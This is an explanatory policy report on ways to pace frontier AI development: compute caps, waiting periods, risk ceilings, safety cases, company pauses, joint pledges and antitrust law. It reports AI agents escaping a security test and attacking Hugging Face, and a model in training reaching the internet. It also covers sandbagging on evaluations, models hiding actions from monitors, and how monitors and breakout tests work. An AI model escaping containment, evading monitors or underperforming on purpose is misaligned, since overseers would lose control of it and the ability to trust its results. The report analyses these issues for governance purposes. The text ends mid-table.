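| Waiting period of 60–90 days from January 2027 | About 2 months until full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months until automation of nearly all white-collar work |
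| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks until the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run while research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The group's model simulates a feedback loop in which compute and research work produce better methods, better methods produce more capable AI systems, and those systems then do more of the research. The forecasters choose values for quantities such as the effect of extra compute on research speed, run the simulation with and without a limit, and compare the dates of the milestones. Because the values are uncertain, the results vary widely, and Lifland reports the middle of the range.

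Because of this loop, a wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself. Slower research delays the next AI model, so that model's help in developing its successor comes even later. A wait of two to three months therefore becomes a delay of up to five months by the last milestone. The six-week pretraining delay shrinks instead, because research continues. Lifland thinks that delay would be slightly longer than modeled.

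A simpler calculation gives a rough check on the one-year estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If a company cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 64% to 15%, its initial pace falls to √(15/64), or 48% of normal. A milestone that was 18 months away then arrives about nine months late. The delay is longer for more distant milestones, but it never exceeds about twelve and a half months, the time compute growth takes to offset the cut. On these assumptions, a delay of about a year is plausible, though a little high for milestones expected soon.

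The least certain assumption is how strongly progress depends on compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would take about 6 times as long to go through the period of rapid progress, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 3.5 and 8. The square-root rule in the previous paragraph gives a factor of only 3.2. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That result assumes that AI cannot set off runaway progress through better software alone, a scenario that worries many supporters of pacing.

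The AI Futures Project also has some reason to estimate a small delay from Anthropic's measures and a large one from its own cap, because it wants a full pause. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to set up something more durable. Lifland welcomes the 60–90 day wait but wants a longer one. The order of the estimates is still credible, because a cap that removes three-quarters of the research compute ought to cause a longer delay than a rule that withholds the newest tool for a few weeks. The exact numbers of months are much less reliable, since the simulation covers a stage of AI development that has not happened yet.

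It also matters when the extra time comes, as the idea of a critical window implies. The August post acknowledges that a constant percentage cap gains most of its time at fairly low levels of capability, although it favors extra time near the end. A waiting period is better at adding time late, because its effect grows as models start to improve faster.

### The capability of the model itself

A capability ceiling bars a company from taking a model past a measured level until some condition is met. It doesn't limit compute or tools. The Altman–Brockman proposal, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, would set such a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The ceiling could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It would apply even to a perfectly aligned model, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. At the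 proposal's first capability threshold, the test would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what the model is doing.

Altman himself calls this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The hardest detail is the measurement. OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other tests. To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

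log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

Small differences in such scores can separate models with very different abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, matched scores to abilities. The model behind the original ChatGPT, which could converse fluently, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning well, scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 answered a series of long-standing mathematical questions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these three scores correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) of about 37%, 40% and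 47% for the correct token.

A limit based on perplexity is hard to set. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but he does not know which ones and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit of 0.7 might stop a harmless model or come too late to stop a dangerous one. Perplexity also mainly tracks pretraining, so a company could improve a model's practical abilities through post-training or longer reasoning without improving its score. A limit "relative to people" would require comparing a model with a person, which the score does not directly allow.

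Rival companies would need to use the same unseen text and the same unit, because they divide text into tokens differently. They would also have a motive to make their models look weak, and the AI Futures Project warns in its August post that a company might train a model to underperform in tests. It suggests giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance training.

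The delay from a capability ceiling has no fixed length, because it lasts until the company meets the safety condition. Pachocki expects companies would have to wait, because he thinks pretraining could begin to advance much faster as soon as 2027 and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up. He wants companies to stop at the first limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

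### The assessed risk

A risk ceiling limits danger directly. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors get the same access to each frontier company as an employee and estimate the probability that its work over the coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator takes a weighted average of these estimates, which must stay below a set figure. Below that figure, the company may move as fast as it likes.

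The group's example figure is 1% per company per month. It rests on three invented assessments: that progress from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, that this would carry a 75% risk of takeover, and that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the arithmetic is:

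- Months of exposure: 3 × 18 = 54.
- Chance of avoiding a takeover throughout: 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.
- If each company adds a risk *r* each month, then (1 − *r*)⁵⁴ = 0.60, so *r* = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094, or about 1%.

At full speed, the same calculation with a 75% total gives about 2.5% a month. But the period lasts 18 months only at full speed, and a ceiling that slows the companies will lengthen it.

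| Length of the period | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly ceiling that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 48 months | 76% | 0.35% |

If the companies took four years and stayed at the 1% ceiling throughout, the total risk would be as high as in the full-speed example. A regulator who wants to hold the total at 40% must therefore set a limit for the whole period and lower the monthly ceiling if the period gets longer. The ceiling can vary from month to month, and the group would set it above the average in the later, more dangerous stages.

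Even a 1% risk per month is extremely high. The August post compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of 1% spread over the hours of a month is nearly 14,000 times that limit.

### When delay lowers the risk

The table above assumes that danger accumulates with time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes two sources of danger, only one of which grows with time. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so each extra month adds to it. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how quickly.

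Slower progress does not by itself reduce either hazard, and it adds state hazard because the same steps take more months. Safety research can lower the total by building up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, concludes that delay reduces risk only if the gain in knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. A pause that sends all research compute to customers, as in the simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposals, may therefore do less good than one that sends it to safety researchers.

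Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up. In his numerical example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety knowledge, so safety research must halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months even if all of the company's compute goes to safety research, so the research takes roughly 17 months. The company has 30 months, the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months and the regulator could not keep both promises.

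The policy that Gan studies most closely puts all compute into safety research first and then repeats the development path the company would have followed. Because compute keeps growing, a company that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half and use the rest for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for both promises to hold under this policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, seven and a half months of learning is enough, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%.

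These results do not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's figures, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from that group and fits the productivity of safety research to the group's judgements. The model treats the rival only as a deadline, so the rival never reacts to what the company does. The favourable results also depend on knowledge from weaker models continuing to protect people from much stronger ones, and Gan finds that the promises become harder to keep when that knowledge loses value. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a short slowdown would produce knowledge that lasts in this way.

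In the model, a rule that fixes how compute is divided also fixes the dates by which AI models arrive, but the level of risk then depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling fixes the level of risk but leaves the length of the delay open. A government that fears a rival will prefer predictable dates, while one that mainly fears an accident will prefer the ceiling, provided somebody can measure the risk.

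### The dispute over safety cases

A company would present a safety case to show that it is below a risk ceiling, or that its safeguards justify passing a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a model or activity is acceptably safe. If the reviewers were not convinced, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections.

The best argument for safety cases is that they reward companies for being safe, while a compute cap treats careful and reckless companies alike. If researchers caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a cap would slow the next training run but leave the misbehaving model in use, whereas a reviewer could insist that the company switch it off. Having to convince reviewers would also give a company a reason to choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people could read, or to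 spend more on monitoring. The company could speed up whenever the evidence of safety was good. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project called a well-run safety-case system its best guess at the ideal in its August post, though it listed the option last because it would take the most preparation.

By 30 November Westover was arguing, for the same group, against relying on safety cases now. His first objection is that they take effect too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. Westover shares Rodriguez's worry about theft and extends it to the algorithms behind a model. He also argues that other countries have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop at some future danger point, and that slowing down today would give them evidence that the company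 is sincere.

His second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Vague standards would also allow favouritism. A regulator could reject the safety case of a company it disliked, and hardly anyone could prove bias. Manipulating a rule that gave every company the same compute share would be much harder.

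Westover also acknowledges the opposite danger, that safety cases could stop development for too long. Without a reliable test, a law that requires proof may never allow a sufficiently capable model to pass, while one that accepts an expert's judgement might allow almost any model through. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra despite the outside researchers' doubts gives some support to his fear that decisions will be too lenient. But those researchers had no power to stop the release, and a law could give reviewers that power.

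Westover would use a cap or a long waiting period while developing a science of risk assessment. This would slow some harmless work, because the rule would apply without anyone having to judge each model. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would avoid that slowdown for now. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes a severe risk. They would encourage a company to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI only if it passed that point. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they want to prepare the measures before deciding whether to use them. Assessors would have an easier task than with a safety case, because it is easier to notice that AI has taken over most of a company's research than to prove that the resulting model is safe. But if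 the threshold is too high, or the assessors notice too late, the company will move its resources only after the fastest and most dangerous progress has begun.

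## What companies do on their own: safety policies, pauses and joint pledges

Frontier companies apply threshold rules to themselves. Most have published a safety framework since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training although no law required it. Companies have also signed joint pledges, two of them alongside governments. A few laws now require companies to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still sets its own thresholds and judges its own models.

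### How a safety framework works

The safety framework in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. The company chose risks that are plausible and measurable, and that would be severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company sets thresholds in advance. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up routes that did not exist before.
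2. Testers measure whether the model reaches a threshold.
3. The company puts the matching safeguards in place. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm while still inside the company.
4. The company's leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and then release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

OpenAI applied this procedure to GPT-6 Astra after concluding on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for all work on Astra and monitored the model whenever it used tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. If these find a likely breach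 of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did when the danger was only suspected. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped during a security test, and OpenAI admits that its monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. The company now wants safeguards that go beyond the framework.

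The bigger weakness is that the company controls all four steps. Rodriguez points out that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes.

### Escape clauses and rewritten promises

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully kept its promise. Anthropic had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but had not published the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the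 2023 policy also called for. A spokesperson called that policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

The lapse did little harm by itself because the ASL-3 safeguards were in place, but it shows how easily a company can change a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's main list of policy changes omitted this change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page included it.

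A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses while a careless one is close behind, the careless one takes the lead. But Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead, depending on what it counts as "significant".

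OpenAI has a similar clause, which says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Rodriguez's summary, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", is harsher than the clause itself. OpenAI's reasoning is sound when a dangerous ability is already freely available, because withholding it protects nobody. However, OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold, and a third company could treat OpenAI's adjustment as grounds for its own.

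### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should decide on a slowdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI said that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. A few weeks later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI halted some of its work without waiting for a government to act. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

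Most of OpenAI's stoppages concerned reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training that relies on scored attempts at tasks. Anthropic's delay concerns pretraining.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long | Trigger | Public evidence | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models in research clusters running code or using internet tools | Work that OpenAI had moved to safer systems | Varied; many workloads were still off on 18 August | Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's post | Each workload meets the new security standard |
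| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Other research, customer products | Two weeks | The attack, and signs that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | OpenAI's post | Safer training environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Same | OpenAI's posts | More evidence that the models are aligned |
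| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Customer services | 11 days, to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI's post, three weeks after the restart | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next frontier model | Smaller research projects, some product releases | At least six weeks, to January | No incident | Share prospectus, Amodei's essay | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

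The restart date of 28 August comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some work in the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI says the safety work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a frontier company, but it excludes the engineers' time and any competitive advantage OpenAI lost.

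#### What OpenAI found in September

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error, got onto the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). People outside the company did not know for 22 days that the pause had ended, which was twice as long as the pause itself.

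OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. It had cut most of the systems' internet connections after the July attack, but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It now trains frontier models without internet access.

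A pause of less than two weeks led to specific repairs, some of which also help other companies. This is good evidence that short pauses can improve security, but weak evidence that they can improve alignment, because a model that cannot reach the internet may still try to. Outsiders also have to take much of the account on trust. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

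#### Whether Anthropic's delay is real

Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October stated that the company had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Amodei's essay of 30 November put the delay at six weeks or more. The two accounts are consistent, but neither gives a date for the delay. Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a pause in training. The prospectus gives the purpose of the delay as protecting model weights and other intellectual property from theft, and the essay adds alignment.

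Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It has repaired over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The staff transfers may slow capability research more than the six-week delay does, because the staff came mainly from the teams that train and run the models.

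The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin. Two new Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still came out on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is also better evidence than the essay because it presented the delay to investors as a financial risk, when the company had every reason to look attractive. But it doesn't show whether the run will restart for good reasons. Amodei promises to extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he has given no measure of satisfaction that an outsider could apply.

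### The race to the top, and what restraint costs

One company's restraint would matter more if its rivals copied it. Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the theory that they would, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In this theory, a careful company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them. It attracts talented people who care about safety, so its rivals have to match its practices to compete for staff. Its published risk analyses also help the public judge the whole industry.

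Amodei gives hiring as an example. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees the same effect, less often, with customers and the media. He also admits to a tension in the theory, because a company influences others more if it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up.

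Safety frameworks are the best evidence for this theory. Anthropic published the first one, and other leading companies followed with their own. But a company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by delaying, and the markets that reward responsible practices can also punish slowness. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, its investors and the best researchers. She expects this pressure to grow, because a rival whose AI can do all of its research may gain several months of progress during a one-month pause.

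Anthropic's own figures put models less than six months old at more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company warns in its prospectus that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. An earlier draft said that staying competitive required a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported. Safety research also competes with other research for chips. In one sample week in July, it received 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development.

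Still, Anthropic has been able to afford some restraint. Amodei has written that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. The company nonetheless went public in November as one of the most valuable in the world. Tech Trenches notes that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the pretraining delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that the delay was popular, but investors clearly did not panic.

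In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The company has since gone somewhat further with its 14-day waiting period. Still, in the prospectus Anthropic presents using AI to build better AI as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company in that position can delay for weeks, but it would struggle to justify a year's delay to its shareholders while OpenAI and Google carried on.

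### What the joint pledges require

If no company wants to slow down first, they could promise to slow down together. The two main pledges of 2026 include rival companies, but neither limits how fast they may develop AI.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and fits on a single page. Each company promised four layers of control:

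- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

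The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. An outside check on whether controls work is an improvement for any company that had none. But the signatories did not agree on a single auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each can choose the ones that suit it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter oversight, since in June the president had ordered a voluntary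 scheme for the government itself to examine frontier models before release.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. This is the Canadian government's list, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan, which attended the meeting but is not on the government's list.

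The developers promised to publish the abilities, limits and known risks of their advanced models, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also develop a common way of evaluating models and publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The repository could be the most useful part, because it would let outsiders compare models from different companies on the same tests.

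BetaKit reported that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary attended the meeting. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. No single pledge covers all the leading American companies, and none covers a leading Chinese one.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise by companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Public reporting, independent evaluation, means of shutdown |
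| Limit on training speed | None | None |
| Who checks | An auditor working with each company | Independent experts, by a method still to be agreed |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |
| Notable absentees | Microsoft, all Chinese companies | Google, Meta, xAI, all Chinese companies |

The Paris Call has no sanctions or binding deadlines, and no international body can order a signatory to halt a model, as Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* notes. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the call's contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

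The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members publish shared guidance on how to test models and write safety frameworks. In 2025 they also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. Members can use this agreement to warn each other about an attack, but it does not commit anyone to train more slowly.

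### How well companies kept earlier promises

Researchers have scored two earlier sets of voluntary commitments. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and others joined later. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025.

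*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with established practice in other dangerous industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 graded companies on what they do as well as what they have promised.

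| Assessment | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on 16 companies, 8 commitments | OpenAI highest at 83%; average just over half; average for securing weights 17% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria applied to 12 frameworks | Scores from 8% to 35% |
| Future of Life Institute | Independent experts grade 8 companies in 6 areas | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, the other five D or D− |

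Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for securing model weights, but the researchers counted only what companies had made public. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing scores the same as one that leaves them exposed. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of accountability than of a lack of security. That is still a serious failing in a voluntary promise, because outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

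The scores for frameworks are harder to explain away, since the researchers judged the documents directly. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice from all twelve would still reach only 52%. If the race to the top worked well for demanding practices, companies would already have copied more of them from one another. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its letter grades deserve some caution, although outside experts assign them. All three assessments also predate the pauses and pledges of 2026, but they do show that companies differ a great deal and that signing the same pledge does not bring them to the same standard.

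### The Asilomar precedent

Researchers have agreed to hold back promising work before. In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, among other things, that the experiments might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it.

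They agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter containment for the riskier ones, but that the most dangerous should remain off limits. The pause had lasted only about seven months. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its research grants. Company safety frameworks similarly require stricter precautions as the risk increases.

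Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals seldom do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner while under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. The biologists risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas a frontier company risks losing revenue, staff and its chance to repay enormous spending on chips.

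The biologists had two other advantages. They could name the experiments that worried them, whereas a frontier training run produces useful and dangerous abilities together. Most of the biologists also depended on public grants, so the funder could enforce the rules once the moratorium ended. No funder has that power over AI companies. Even in biology, the 1976 guidelines did not bind private companies that took no public money. Asilomar therefore suggests that experts can agree on a short pause, but the rules that lasted relied on a government agency.

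### Why competition law gets in the way

Unlike the biologists, AI companies also have reason to fear a cartel case, because they sell competing products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal in themselves, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train fewer models or release them later, a prosecutor or a customer who wanted the better model sooner could call that a restriction on output.

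Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to design cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and anyone who thought competition was dangerous in a particular trade had to ask Congress for an exception.

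Two cases against carmakers more closely resemble a joint slowdown. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A regulator might well care that the carmakers were slowing a technology that protected the public, while AI companies would be slowing one that may endanger it. But in both cases rivals agreed on how fast a technology should improve, as AI companies would under a pacing agreement.

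The risk depends on the kind of cooperation:

| Cooperation | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own decision | Very low |
| Rivals jointly ask the government for a law | Very low; the courts protect joint lobbying |
| Rivals share reports of attacks and security flaws | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Rivals develop common safety tests through an open process | Low to moderate |
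| One company publicly offers to slow down if named rivals do | Uncertain; regulators may see an invitation to collude |
| Rivals agree on release dates, training schedules or compute budgets | High |

This ranking helps explain what the companies have done so far, because the cooperation that would slow the race most also carries the most legal risk. In 2026, companies decided individually to pause, and the White House Accord and the Frontier Model Forum cover controls, standards and warnings.

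Existing law partly protects companies that coordinate from antitrust claims. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. If these groups notify the government, they can be held liable only for the actual harm instead of three times that amount. The act was not written to protect agreements to do less research. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic so that rival suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Using it to slow AI training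 would require the administration's support, and Trump does not want a slowdown.

The White House Accord does not provide the limited antitrust exemption that Amodei wants, because a president cannot change the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary pledge. Congress could write an exemption that let companies agree on safety standards, or on a temporary slowdown, under a regulator's supervision. The exemption would have to be narrow, or companies could use it to agree on prices or shut out smaller rivals. A law that directly limited how fast companies could develop AI would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other.

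## What governments require now, and the laws proposed to slow training

A law binds all the companies it covers, so none of them has to rely on the others to hold back voluntarily. But the frontier AI laws in Europe and the US states mostly require companies to plan, test and report, and none limits how fast a company may make its models more capable.

### The main laws compared

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

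California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the compute threshold ten times higher and also consider revenue.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
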